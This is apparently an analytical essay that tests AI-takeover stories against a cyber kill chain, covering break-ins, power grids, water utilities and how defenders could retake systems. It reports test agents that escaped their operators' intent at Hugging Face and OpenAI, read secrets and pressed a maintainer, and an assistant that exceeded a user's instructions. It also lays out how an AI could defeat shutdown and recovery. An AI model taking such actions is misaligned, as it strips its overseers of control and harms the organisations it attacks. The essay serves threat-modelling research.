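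One maintainer's refusal is weak evidence that people can resist this kind of pressure, since human attackers often get into networks by deceiving staff over the phone. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the test as one of several incidents across the sector in which agents under test did things their operators had not intended. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and had resumed most of its evaluations by October.

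There are now real examples of AI breaking into targets that had a leaked login or a flawed system that outsiders could reach. If the target in a story has neither, the author still has to explain how the AI got in. A zero-day would be a reasonable explanation, but the story should leave time to find one.

### Gaining rights and spreading

Privilege escalation is the stage most often missing from the seven stories, but it may be one of the easier gaps to fill. At Hugging Face, an old setup mistake had given one shared account far more authority than it needed. When the agents stole its credential late on 11 July, they gained administrator rights in several clusters at once. noze argues that three ordinary mistakes like this did more than any unknown flaw to make the incident serious.

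The model's ability still mattered. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent got its own code running on a Hugging Face server by a method another agent had already used. When it tried to read stored secrets from the wider cluster, the system blocked it. Agents using the research model went much further. The two models may have had different opportunities, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it is consistent with GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy.

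An AI company's own network may be no safer. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model became administrators of a cluster in OpenAI's research environment, and agents read 956 secrets from the company's credential store. These agents started inside OpenAI, while Sable's copies may have started outside Galvanic. Even so, the agents showed that an AI can gain high-level access at a leading AI developer.

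Sable also needs to get its altered weights into use, and having the access to change them may not be enough. At Hugging Face, agents gained permission to change source code and submitted a draft change, but nobody merged it. At OpenAI, they replaced a trusted file in an internal store with one of their own, but OpenAI found no sign that any program ran it. A demand statement for Sable should therefore include passing whatever checks Galvanic makes before it releases a model.

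There is also good evidence that AI agents can move laterally within one company. Few of the banned users in Anthropic's ATT&CK study asked for help with this, but the agents in July did it without being told to. They reached the clusters and a private network on which Hugging Face had enrolled 181 devices. Results on the two AISI ranges show that other models can do similar work repeatedly.

The machines inside each of these networks were connected, so a stolen credential could open many of them. Galvanic might keep its weights on a network with no link to the office, and a credential stolen in the office would be useless without a path to that network. The published results don't settle how well current models cope with that kind of separation. Spreading across many companies is a further problem, because each has its own credentials and security mistakes. Hundreds of agents could attack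 many companies in parallel, but in July most of them worked on one company.

The agents also did not have to move themselves, because their models ran on OpenAI's computers and they sent commands from there to machines elsewhere. Many of their runs ended early on 12 July, including those of all the central coordinators that METR identified, and activity against Hugging Face then dropped sharply. METR doesn't know why so many ended at once. In a story like Gwern's, where the AI runs on the machines it has captured, lateral movement also requires those machines to be powerful enough to run the model, and the AI must copy its weights to them without anyone stopping the transfer.

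### Attacking while someone is watching

The main remaining uncertainty about attacks on well-defended targets is how an AI would fare if defenders noticed the intrusion early and reacted. There is little evidence about this. In July, both companies' tools raised alarms before or during the attack, but people were slow to understand them, and the ranges had no security staff.

AISI's own incident comes closest. The agents' unauthorised activity began on 25 July and went unnoticed for three days. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and within an hour staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. But AISI controlled the computers the agents were working on, so it could switch them off. A victim can block an attacker's access but usually can't shut down the attacker's own computers.

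The agents that attacked Hugging Face disguised some of their traffic, but their thousands of failed actions still gave the defenders a lot to notice. A quieter attacker would have to try fewer things and wait longer between attempts, which would increase the time in each demand statement. It would probably also need to know more in advance, since it couldn't learn as much by trial and error. The published results don't show how much the agents' success depended on being able to fail so often.

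Developers may have a better chance than victims of noticing an attack. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That monitoring examines the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, while a victim such as Hugging Face sees only the actions. Such monitoring might not have helped Galvanic, whose safeguard couldn't read Sable's reasoning.

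The events at OpenAI suggest one plausible reason why Galvanic doesn't notice the break-in. The staff on call could have received an alert, traced it to a routine test, and let the test continue.

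## When control is granted and no break-in is needed

The agents that attacked Hugging Face took thousands of actions to get inside, most of which failed. If the company had installed those agents itself and made them administrators, they would have needed almost none of that work. Some takeover stories rely on access granted in this way, so a story without a break-in isn't always missing a step.

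MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* (2025) argues in detail that superintelligent systems will probably end up controlling important parts of the economy and infrastructure without any hostile act, as people willingly hand over control and miss their chance to take it back. The essay sets aside how such systems would come to have harmful goals. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but the essay belongs to a series in which each piece represents only its author's views.

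### Four premises and the objections to them

The argument starts from the premise that the most capable system is the most widely deployed. Companies connect the best AI they can afford to anything it might improve, and they switch when a better one appears. An early example is Google, which used DeepMind's AI in 2016 to cut the energy needed for cooling its servers by 40%. A system able to threaten humanity would be the most powerful one available, so it would probably already be running much of the economy.

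But deployment depends on more than ability. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, most of about 50 systems for making decisions about people, such as predicting crime, still use decades-old statistical techniques, largely because complex models are hard to test for safety. That evidence is getting old, though, and CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, reports that organisations increasingly use AI agents in mission-critical environments. Even in those environments, the most capable models may be far from the machinery. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with agencies in six other countries, places language models mainly on business networks and simpler predictive models near the equipment. The best model may still be unreleased. An unreleased research model carried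 out most of the July attack, and *AI 2027* also describes a growing gap between a company's internal models and its public ones.

The second premise is that competition punishes firms that check their AI's work. In the author's example, two investment firms have equally good trading AIs. One studies every recommendation before acting on it, while the other follows them blindly, makes far more trades and earns much more money.

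Self-driving cars are a counterexample. The Knight essay argues that Cruise fell behind Waymo, a more cautious rival, partly because regulators revoked Cruise's licence, and that poor safety contributed to the failure of Uber's self-driving unit. It acknowledges that social media companies faced less pressure to be careful, because harm is harder to trace to their products. Utilities are more like the car companies, since blackouts are easy to notice. They also often have no local competitor, but they may still fail to check AI systems carefully. An expert quoted by Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, thinks most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. Wilden also reports that the difficulty of auditing AI is holding back its wider use.

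The third premise is that people become dependent on the system. If AI lets a hospital save 200 lives a week instead of 100, removing it would mean 100 more deaths a week. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar process in which AI-run operations move so fast that only more AI can keep up. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) reports that the state's regulators already see such a risk in utilities' use of AI. CISA's guidance warns that operators may lose the skills to run equipment by hand.

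However, a hospital that depends on AI may not depend on one particular AI. The MIRI essay argues that AI is making it cheaper to switch systems, which helps the best model spread but would also help a worried customer get rid of it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people who delegate work may keep the right to decide and the option of a replacement. That option is worth less if every alternative is much weaker or equally untrustworthy.

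The last premise is that shutting the system down requires an agreement that people will not reach. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting the nation's power for two minutes as a tribute. After an outcry, the country settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of the lights. On this view, a costly shutdown of AI would meet much stronger opposition, because some experts would always argue that the danger had not yet arrived.

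In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects to scenarios in which society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The criticism targets other papers on gradual loss of control, but it applies here too. New technology has often provoked organised resistance, from English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 to recent strikes over AI in the creative industries. Countries also adopt AI at different speeds, so some may depend on it much less than others. Those countries could stop using it without a worldwide agreement, and a single company can cancel an AI's account on its own. The premise that there would be no meaningful opposition is strongest for a system that runs in many places at once and can do serious harm from any of them.

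The argument gives good reason to expect that a great many organisations will give AI some access, but less reason to expect that any particular organisation will give it enough access to run a plant.

### The six stages for an installed AI

Being installed by an operator removes one stage completely and makes others easier.

| Stage | Effect of installation | What the AI may still need |
|---|---|---|
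| Reconnaissance | Shrinks | Knowledge of systems outside its job |
| Initial access | Bypassed | Nothing, at this operator |
| Privilege escalation | Shrinks, or disappears if the job carries full rights | Any rights beyond those of its job |
| Lateral movement | Shrinks | A path to systems outside its job, and a login they accept |
| Actions on objectives | Remains | A way to turn its access into the result the story requires |
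| Recovery denial | Remains | A way to stop the operator from closing its account |

The more access an operator grants an AI, the less privilege escalation it needs. Security specialists recommend "least privilege", which means giving each user only the access a task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and its international partners advise organisations to limit AI agents to low-risk tasks and strictly control their rights. Operators may not follow this advice, and TechNation lists "privilege creep", the gradual build-up of rights, among the risks of using agents. *AI 2027* includes a small example, in which people at first approve every purchase an AI makes but later let small ones go through automatically. A writer could make an AI's broad access believable by describing several years of such changes.

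Recovery denial may even be harder for an installed AI than for an intruder, because the operator already knows the AI is there and controls its account. The operator would have to find an intruder first.

### A maintenance scheduler at one water utility

Suppose a water utility uses an AI agent to schedule maintenance. The agent runs on the office network and works from a copy of the pump data that the control network exports every night. It can read the repair records, the staff rota and the spare parts list. It can also send work orders to the repair crews and buy parts up to a spending limit.

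With these permissions alone, the agent could do some harm by postponing the repair of a worn pump until the pump failed. That would be slow and unreliable, since a crew member might notice the noise and fix the pump anyway. Even if this worked, the agent would have damaged the water supply without gaining control of it.

To start or stop a pump, the scheduler would still have to break into the control network, as the attacker at Monterrey's water utility tried and failed to do. It would start from roughly the same position as that attacker, inside the office network, but its presence wouldn't raise an alarm, and it would learn a lot about the plant from the exported data. CISA warns in its guidance that gathering such data in one place could help attackers plan more targeted damage.

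Permission to control one utility's systems doesn't give the agent access to another's. The agent has an account on one company's systems, and the neighbouring company has its own accounts, network and equipment. Even if both companies buy the same product, each copy can reach only what its own customer has connected.

If 40 utilities bought the product, one successful sales campaign would have replaced 40 intrusions and given the AI a foothold in each company. This is where the MIRI argument is most useful to a storyteller. To act together, the copies would still need a way to communicate between companies, and each would have to get into its own utility's control network. A vendor's master account might reach all 40 customers at once, but a writer whose story relies on one should mention it.

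Official records of such arrangements are beginning to appear. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) describes an order requiring the state's utilities to report twice a year how they use AI and what kind of model they use. They already use it for inspections, outages and customer service. The reports could show how widely utilities use AI, but readers can't infer an AI's access rights from its job. An AI that predicts outages might have access only to weather data and maps, or it might also have a login to the control room.

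### Three routes that stories run together

On its own, the claim that people "gave the AI control" could mean that an operator gave the AI access for a job, that the AI deceived or recruited someone, or that people openly handed it authority. Each of these would need different evidence.

When an AI has been given access for a job, the evidence would be a list of what its account can reach and logs showing that it used the account for something its owner hadn't approved. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a minor case from August 2026 in which an AI assistant booking gym classes for a user changed the booking system to reserve places further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the assistant could not undo. The case shows that an agent can exceed its instructions while doing an ordinary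 job, but it gives little indication of whether an agent with access to a maintenance schedule could gain control of a pump.

If an AI deceives or recruits someone, the evidence should show what that person believed or was promised, what access they could grant, and whether a colleague also had to approve it. Persuading one person wouldn't be enough if the control room required two people to agree. An author shouldn't assume that such attempts always work. When AISI's test agents pressed a software maintainer to approve their code in July, the maintainer refused.

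Deception and recruitment are ways of carrying out initial access, so they are coded as stated or compressed, not bypassed. Access counts as granted only if the person had the authority to give it and knew who was receiving it. The technician at the tile company's help desk thought he was resetting a salesman's password, so he did not grant the gang access. The managers in *AI 2027* know they are giving power to Agent-5, so this counts as a grant even though they are wrong about its aims.

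Openly granted authority differs from a break-in because the AI can act through people. An AI with authority over a waterworks doesn't need a login for the pumps if the staff operate them on its orders. The evidence for this kind of control would be a law, a board decision or a standing order, together with signs that people obey the AI and an account of how they could reverse the decision. A government could grant authority over every utility in the country at once, so 40 separate grants would be unnecessary.

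Control may also shift to AI systems without any single decision to hand it over. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a future in which people may stay rich while AI systems make a growing share of economic decisions. Evidence of such a shift would have to come from trends, such as changes in how often managers overrule an AI and whether they still can.

A plot may use all three routes. The scheduler gets its job legitimately, persuades an engineer to lend it a control-room login, and eventually runs the company with the board's approval. Evidence for the first step doesn't support the other two. Google's cooling system, for example, shows that a company will give AI a useful job in its data centres, but not that the company would let AI decide who can enter them or when to shut them down.

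### When to code a stage as bypassed

When a story relies on granted access, a stage counts as bypassed only if the story states who granted the access, what it covered, and why nobody withdrew it. A passage that mentions a grant but omits any of these details counts as compressed, and the demand statement should cover what is missing.

The last condition applies once the owner has a reason to object. The earlier example, "In March the power company had put the AI in charge of its substations," is enough if the AI shuts the substations down before anyone suspects it. If the company has been worried for months, the story also needs a reason why the company left the AI in charge.

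The rule about permission doesn't change the codes for the seven stories. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps extending access because it is racing China and its American rivals. In Clymer's story, OpenEye's oversight has failed, so the company sees no reason to withdraw U3's access. Clippy's bypass relies on a software flaw, so the rule doesn't apply.

The MIRI essay could help an author explain why nobody withdrew the access, since dependence and disagreement are both plausible reasons, but it can't supply the operator's name or the list of systems. One sentence can cover all three: "The water company gave the AI control of its pumps, and kept it on after two floods because nobody left on the staff could run them by hand." The AI can then skip initial access, privilege escalation and lateral movement for those pumps, but all three stages still apply to the pumps in the next town.

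## From office networks to physical equipment

The maintenance AI at the water utility had a legitimate account but couldn't start a pump. A story that goes straight from "the AI got into the power company" to "the AI took control of the grid" leaves out how the AI got past the same obstacle and most of the engineering that follows. The second half of Assante and Lee's industrial kill chain covers this engineering, in which the intruder prepares an attack for one specific plant and carries it out.

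The work missing from these takeover stories can be divided into four steps: the attacker has to cross from the office network to the control network, learn how the plant runs, build and test an attack for it, and produce a physical effect that the safety systems and staff don't counteract.

### Demand statements for one power station

The times in the table are rough judgements for a skilled human team that is already inside the office network of a single power station. The steps can overlap.

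| | Crossing to the control network | Learning the process | Building and testing the attack | Producing the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | A link between the two networks, and a login that works on the far side | The plant's drawings, settings and live readings | Similar equipment, or a good simulation of it | A working path to the controllers at the chosen moment |
| Knowledge | Which office machines connect to the plant | What each controller does, and how the station normally behaves | How the equipment reacts to unusual commands | How the safety systems and the staff will respond |
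| Time | Hours to weeks | Weeks to months | Weeks to months | Minutes to stop the station; as long as the story requires to run it |
| Tools and infrastructure | The channel already in use in the office | Storage for the data, and an engineer's understanding of it | Software that issues commands in the controllers' own protocols | The same software, and a way to keep the staff from overriding it |
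| Tolerance of being noticed | Low | Low, though much of the work is quiet reading | High, if the testing happens somewhere else | Low until the effect begins, and low throughout if the intruder wants to run the station |

Some plants have controllers on the public internet, so an intruder who finds them doesn't need to go through the office network. In Fortune's *America hacked Venezuela's grid to literally turn off the lights* (2026), a researcher describes scans that found thousands of critical devices exposed this way, from hospital equipment to substation relays. Anyone with the right search terms could see them. A writer could skip the office network by mentioning that the plant's controllers were online.

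Learning the process takes longer because commands mean little by themselves. Being able to open and close valve 14 is useless until an intruder knows what the valve feeds, what normally happens when it closes, and what else will shut down in response. In Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, Markus Mueller of the industrial security firm Nozomi Networks says that attackers might once have had to obtain the devices or pore over technical manuals. AI has made that part easier. But a manual covers only the controller model, not how a particular plant has connected and configured it, which is in the plant's own records.

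### Ukraine in 2015 and 2016

AI takeover stories rarely mention testing, but two real attacks on Ukraine's power grid show why it matters. TechCentral, a technology news site, describes the December 2015 attack as the first known cyberattack to cause a power cut. Intruders hit three electricity companies and left hundreds of thousands of homes without power for six hours. According to SecurityBrief UK, they reportedly began with deceptive emails, stole credentials, moved into the operational systems and remotely opened breakers, the switches that cut the current on a line.

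The operators limited the harm mainly by going back to manual control, according to an analysis by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Knake cites the analysis in *A Cyberattack on the U.S. Power Grid*, a memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations. He adds that most experts think American operators would find the same switch difficult, because their grid is more complex and some newer systems may not allow manual control at all.

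A year later, intruders attacked a substation on the high-voltage transmission network and blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. Tomes (2024), in *Electric grid cyberattack*, explains that their malware located the control equipment automatically and opened the breakers. It also deleted files to slow the repair and tried to disable the protective relays, which disconnect equipment to prevent damage. If the relays had been disabled, restoring power could have damaged the transformers. The attempt failed because the malware implemented the equipment's communication protocol badly.

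A rehearsal on the same equipment would probably have exposed that mistake. The attackers were capable and had succeeded at least once before against the same country's grid, yet they still got the most ambitious part of the attack wrong. An AI in a story could make fewer mistakes, but it would still need something to test its attack on, or a good reason to trust that the attack would work untested.

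### Disrupting, damaging and operating

The intruders in Kyiv disrupted the substation but failed to damage it. Disrupting equipment means stopping it, while damaging it means breaking it badly enough that someone must repair or replace it. Operating it means making it do what the intruder wants for as long as the intruder wants, and nobody in the Ukrainian attacks tried to do that.

Safety systems shut equipment down when something looks wrong, which helps an intruder who wants a blackout. An intruder who wants to wreck a generator has to defeat those systems, and one who wants to run the generator has to keep it inside its safe range day after day. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, points out that industrial systems can be so sensitive to unexpected commands that even a failed attack could interrupt a service.

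Damaging equipment is harder than disrupting its operation, and the effects last longer. According to Tomes, operators can usually reverse a cascading blackout, in which one failure sets off others, within about 24 hours if nothing is broken. Large generators and transformers, however, take months to manufacture. Experts disagree about whether a remote attacker could destroy a generator under real conditions. The US government destroyed one in a 2007 test, but the engineers had first turned off all the protective equipment.

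Whoever runs a grid has to keep generation matched to demand from moment to moment. If demand rises and generation doesn't, the generators slow down and relays may start disconnecting equipment. They have to do this while fuel runs low, parts wear out and storms bring down lines, and very little of this work is hacking. An AI that seized the control room and lost the staff would also need robots, or other people, to do the repairs.

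The seven stories need different things from physical equipment.

| Story | What it needs | Equipment involved |
|---|---|---|
| Gwern | Operating | Drones and missiles, then power for Clippy's own computers once almost everyone is dead |
| Clymer | Operating | Hidden industrial bases, which U3 has to run but may not have to seize |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Operating | Factories and robots that people hand over |
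| Sable, quoted passages | None of the three | The break-in changes another AI's weights |
| Dubber and Lazar | Disrupting or damaging | Power, water and fuel supplies in their general warning; only records in their worked example |
| RAND's Robot Insurgency | Operating, though disruption might be enough for water and power | Vehicles, drones, robots and factories |
| Lloyd's | Damaging | 50 generators |

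In stories where an AI ends up running things, it mostly has to operate equipment, and the blackouts in Ukraine are poor evidence that it could. The blackouts support Dubber and Lazar's warning about disruption much better than they support the end of Gwern's story, where Clippy has to keep its power on after killing the people who supplied it.

### Tests of AI on industrial systems

AISI built an industrial range called Cooling Tower as well as The Last Ones, its simulated corporate network. AISI's paper on both ranges, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

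Claude Mythos Preview failed to finish Cooling Tower in April 2026. AISI warned that this didn't necessarily show a weakness with industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the range's IT sections. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed in the same way, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. This appears to be AISI's latest published score for the range, as its July comparison of downloadable models gives no separate result for it.

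The success in May came on an undefended network that the model already had access to. The three-in-ten figure is also old, and probably too low for the best current models. Mythos Preview's difficulty in April was with office systems, and newer models are much better at those. Zero Energy simulates the office network of a company doing sensitive research. GPT-6.2 Astra started with no login for the company's Windows systems, and its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). But Zero Energy doesn't test what a model would do once it reached a plant.

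The consulting firm Booz Allen tested this in an isolated laboratory with industrial equipment. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the AI models met every objective in eight scenarios. In one case, they got from a compromise at the edge of the network to the control network in just over 16 minutes. The attacker at Monterrey's water utility had failed at that step nine months earlier. The models also found their way around unfamiliar systems, changed their approach when blocked, and moved physical equipment within minutes.

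The laboratory result is strong evidence that current AI can cross into a control network and issue working commands. It is weaker evidence that AI could have a lasting effect on a real plant, where staff can intervene and one moving part is a small piece of a large process. It doesn't show whether an AI could run a station for a month.

Frenos, an industrial security company, tested the planning step separately. Sabin reports that its researchers gave ten unnamed models information about possible targets and asked them to plan the steps of an attack. In 2,520 attempts to build a complete plan, three models succeeded about 90% of the time. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts, below the best foreign open-weight model at 36.2%. The best American open-weight model succeeded in 5.2%. Because Frenos didn't name the models, outsiders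 can't check whether some scored badly because they refused to help.

These models only had to write plans, and Frenos had already supplied facts that a real intruder would have to collect. But the researchers used a simple setup and expect better tools to raise the scores. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reports a related finding that Claude could help hackers develop attack strategies against controllers used by water utilities and other industries.

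So readers now have much less reason to doubt that a story's AI could cross into a single site's control network, figure out unfamiliar equipment and make something move. A year ago, a demand statement for these steps might have listed a rare specialist.

### The attacks of summer 2026

By the summer of 2026, people were attacking real utilities with some help from AI. The newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, reports that cyberattacks hit more than 100 US water facilities in July, including 30 in Minnesota. In some towns the hackers changed the water pressure, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. Around the same time, hackers broke into a British power plant, which shut down for four days without affecting the country's wider power supply. The Telegraph attributed that attack to a group backed by Iran.

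On 19 August, CISA warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script to exploit a type of device common in critical infrastructure. Axios reported that the same type of device had played a key role in the attacks on water systems. The warning shows that AI wrote some of the code in use by August, but not that an AI chose the targets or ran the intrusions, or that the hackers already had the script in July.

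Even less is known about the British plant. Mueller told Axios that the type of plant and the devices the hackers had reached were still unknown. He said he had medium confidence that the same group carried out the attacks in both countries, so any suspicion that AI played a part in the British attack depends largely on that link. None of the public accounts describes an AI acting on its own.

The number of water facilities may matter more for takeover stories. The Center for AI Safety cites an analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explaining why these facilities used to be unattractive targets. Each one serves a small area, so breaking in was hardly worth a skilled person's time. If AI does most of the hacking, an attacker can go after a great many of them at once.

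Attacks on more than 100 facilities caused only limited disruption. Water systems in different towns are mostly separate, so trouble doesn't spread between them. Electricity grids are connected, so a failure in the right place can spread a long way. An attacker who wants a national blackout could therefore cause more disruption per site, but would have to choose the sites well and attack them at the same time.

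### A $100 billion blackout

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, examines whether people could use AI to cause $100 billion of economic damage in its 2026 paper *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* It estimates that this would require leaving about 100 million people without power for roughly a week. That would be about 10,000 times more disruptive than any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

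A rough calculation using the 2015 attack in Ukraine gives a similar answer. If 250,000 homes lost power for six hours, that was 1.5 million home-hours. A hundred million people without power for 168 hours comes to 16.8 billion person-hours, about 11,000 times as much. Counting people instead of homes in Ukraine would lower the ratio to perhaps 4,000 or 5,000.

The gap looks much smaller when GovAI's scenario is compared with accidents. Knake notes that the Northeast blackout of 2003 left 50 million people without power for four days and cost between $4 billion and $10 billion. Measured in person-days without power, GovAI's scenario is only three and a half times larger. A grid can therefore fail on nearly this scale without an attacker. The harder part for an attacker would be keeping the grid down for a week while thousands of people worked to restore it.

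GovAI analyses two ways of doing this. An attacker could physically damage critical equipment, or trigger a cascading blackout and then sustain it. GovAI found no single narrow technical skill, in either case, that an attacker lacks and that would make the whole attack possible. The limiting factor appears to be the operational capacity to coordinate many different capabilities in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

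A story in which an AI brings down the grid has to explain how the attacker coordinates its intrusions. The attacker must choose sites that will bring the grid down together, keep hidden access to all of them until the slowest intrusion succeeds, replace any access it loses, and make every agent wait until the same moment to act. An author can explain a technical skill, such as finding a flaw in a certain make of relay, by making the AI clever enough, but coordination is a problem of organisation. Cooling Tower, Booz Allen's laboratory and Frenos' planning test don't measure coordination, because each involves attacking one target at a time.

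Staying hidden gets harder as the number of sites grows. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker needs 100 sites and that each intrusion independently has a 2% chance of alerting someone before the attack begins. The chance that nobody notices any of them is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. Breaking into 20 extra sites to allow for failures would reduce that chance to about 9%. One discovery needn't ruin the plan if utilities don't warn each other, and Knake found information sharing among them weak when he wrote. He thought better sharing could greatly reduce an attacker's chances of taking down several targets.

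A demand statement for "the AI blacked out the country" might therefore read:

- Access: working access to the controls of dozens to hundreds of sites, with some to spare.
- Knowledge: how each site works, and which combination of sites would bring down the grid and keep it down.
- Time: months at least, with the earliest access surviving until the last is ready.
- Tools and infrastructure: software for several makes of equipment, a way to coordinate the agents, and computers that will keep running during the blackout.
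- Tolerance of being noticed: very low until the attack begins.

AI systems might be better at this than human teams. They can run as hundreds of copies, and Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, told Sabin that AI doesn't have a problem with patience. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also organised themselves without human help, but they concentrated on one company and their activity was conspicuous. A grid attack would require agents to work quietly across many companies for months, and no published case shows them doing this.

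### How other estimates compare

Tomes reached a similar view of the difficulty two years earlier, in a two-week research project whose conclusions he calls tentative. He started from the Lloyd's scenario and argued that if attackers damaged 50 generators, operators could still use reserves and undamaged plants to restore about 90% of the service within a day. He estimated that attackers would have to damage about 400 generators in the eastern American grid to keep half the power off for more than a day.

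He thought it more plausible that attackers would destabilise the grid repeatedly from fewer sites, so that operators became afraid to reconnect it. Both of his routes resemble GovAI's, and he also saw the number of systems to compromise as a major reason such attacks are difficult. But he thought repetition could save attackers more effort than GovAI's summary might suggest. Utilities often buy the same equipment, so attacking 50 generators should take less than 50 times the effort of attacking one.

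Tomes put the probability of such an attack at 0.1 to 1% per year, calling this an informed subjective guess. Part of his reasoning is now out of date. In 2024 he expected language models to be of limited use against industrial systems because manufacturers keep the technical details private, but in Booz Allen's tests, models coped with unfamiliar industrial systems. His point about scale has held up better because it doesn't depend on what a model knows about controllers.

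Other models also imply that an attacker would need to hit many targets. In one scenario from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), about one million of a single large American utility's seven to nine million customers lose power. If each customer is a household of two or three people, cutting power to 100 million people would take around 40 attacks of that size, unless the failures spread by themselves.

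Modelling by the firm Gridlock suggests that an attacker could black out all of Britain by compromising about 400 of the battery units that support the grid. Batteries International reports an estimated cost of £2 billion to £10 billion. The attacker might not have to break into each unit separately, though. If one company manages many of them remotely, an intruder might reach all of those through that company, which would avoid much of the coordination problem.

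Johansmeyer (2025), in *Lights Out*, also considers a large-scale attack on the grid extremely difficult. Consistent with this, the United States had avoided a large-scale breach of its grid as of March 2026, according to McDonnell (2026) in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*. But this may reflect restraint as well as difficulty. GovAI thinks the most capable states may already be able to mount a $100 billion attack, but that the prospect of retaliation or escalation deters them outside active conflict.

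### What a takeover would need from the grid

GovAI wrote about misuse by people, and its conclusions are mainly about when AI developers should adopt safeguards. It considers the $100 billion scenario a poor trigger for costly measures aimed only at grid attacks, because an AI that let less skilled people carry out an attack that large would probably pose more serious risks in other fields. GovAI suggests that attacks causing $10 billion of damage, which appear qualitatively easier, may be a more useful threshold.

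Unlike a state, a rogue AI has no territory for another country to bomb, so the threat of retaliation might do little to restrain it. But it needs electricity, and if its copies depend on American data centres, blacking out 100 million people for a week could shut down many of those centres once their backup power ran out. A story in which the AI attacks the grid therefore needs an explanation of where the AI is running at the time.

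GovAI's attackers also only want to cut the power. An AI that needs the power on and under its control has to operate the equipment, which is harder at every site. Few takeover stories require an AI to do this for a whole country. Controlling one power station, the line from it to a data centre, and the data centre itself might be enough to keep the AI running. This reduces the targets from hundreds to a handful and removes most of the coordination problem, but the AI then needs people to deliver fuel and repair turbines, and those people may know that they are powering the AI's computers.

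## Keeping control after defenders respond

The people who deliver fuel to a captured power station can stop. An AI that has seized the station, the power line and a data centre has to keep them delivering, or manage without them, for as long as the story lasts.

Ordinary attackers rarely have to keep control after defenders respond, because they can take what they want and leave. According to a 2026 report on highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, ransomware gangs take about four days on average to go from first access to locking up a victim's data. Espionage takes longer. The SolarWinds campaign ran for roughly nine to 15 months, largely because the victims didn't know about it. An AI that openly runs a power station has lost that protection, and defenders know which building to go to.

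### Six ways to take a system back

The table lists what defenders can do once they know that an AI controls their systems. The last column is a judgement, in general terms, about what the AI would need.

| Defenders' response | Why it helps | What defeating it would demand |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the network | Commands from outside stop arriving | Copies of the AI already running on the cut-off side, or a route that the defenders don't know about |
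| Change credentials | Stolen logins stop working | Control of the system that issues logins, or footholds that don't need one |
| Restore from backups | Clean software replaces altered software | Access to every backup, including those kept offline |
| Run equipment by hand | Staff no longer need the computers | Equipment with no manual controls, or staff who obey the AI |
| Cut the power | The AI's computers stop | A power supply that people can't reach, or copies somewhere else |
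| Replace the hardware | Anything hidden in the old machines goes with them | Control of the suppliers, or more damage than they can make good |

An AI could defeat the first three responses with more hacking, if it did most of the work before anyone reacted. The other three put people in physical contact with the machines. A stolen password doesn't stop an engineer from switching a breaker by hand, as operators did in Ukraine to restore power. To stop the engineer, the AI needs robots, guards or human allies. That may be why *AI 2027* gives its AIs a robot army and Clymer's U3 relies on war and disease.

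Defenders also have to get several of these steps right at the same time. Changing passwords does little if the AI controls the server that issues them, and a restored system may still have the flaw that let the AI in. OpenAI rebuilt the service its agents had compromised and resumed its tests, and a day later the agents were back on the internet.

Shutting systems down also has drawbacks. The 2026 report recommends a graded response, from suspending an account to using an emergency power switch on site. It prefers physical switches because a skilled AI might sabotage digital ones. Some researchers have considered temporarily making large parts of the internet unreachable, but this would require many countries to cooperate and would also cut off everyone else. Even for a selective shutdown, defenders need to know what to switch off, and RAND's players had to ask for a list.

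A demand statement for "the AI held the data centre for a month" might read:

- Access: administrator rights over the logins, the backups, and the controls for power and cooling, all at the same time.
- Knowledge: where the owner keeps each backup, who can enter the building, and which switches work without a computer.
- Time: weeks of preparation before the owner notices, then a month of constant defence.
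- Tools and infrastructure: a second site that can run the AI, and some means of keeping people away from the switches.
- Tolerance of being noticed: very low during the preparation, and high afterwards.

The switches are the hardest item to explain in a takeover story, because the owner can send someone to turn them off on the first day.

### Maersk after NotPetya

An attacker can destroy a great deal without preventing a company from returning to business, as Maersk's recovery shows. Maersk is a Danish company that ships about one in seven of the world's containers. On 27 June 2017, a wiper (malware that destroys data) called NotPetya spread through its computers. The 2026 report attributes NotPetya to Russia.

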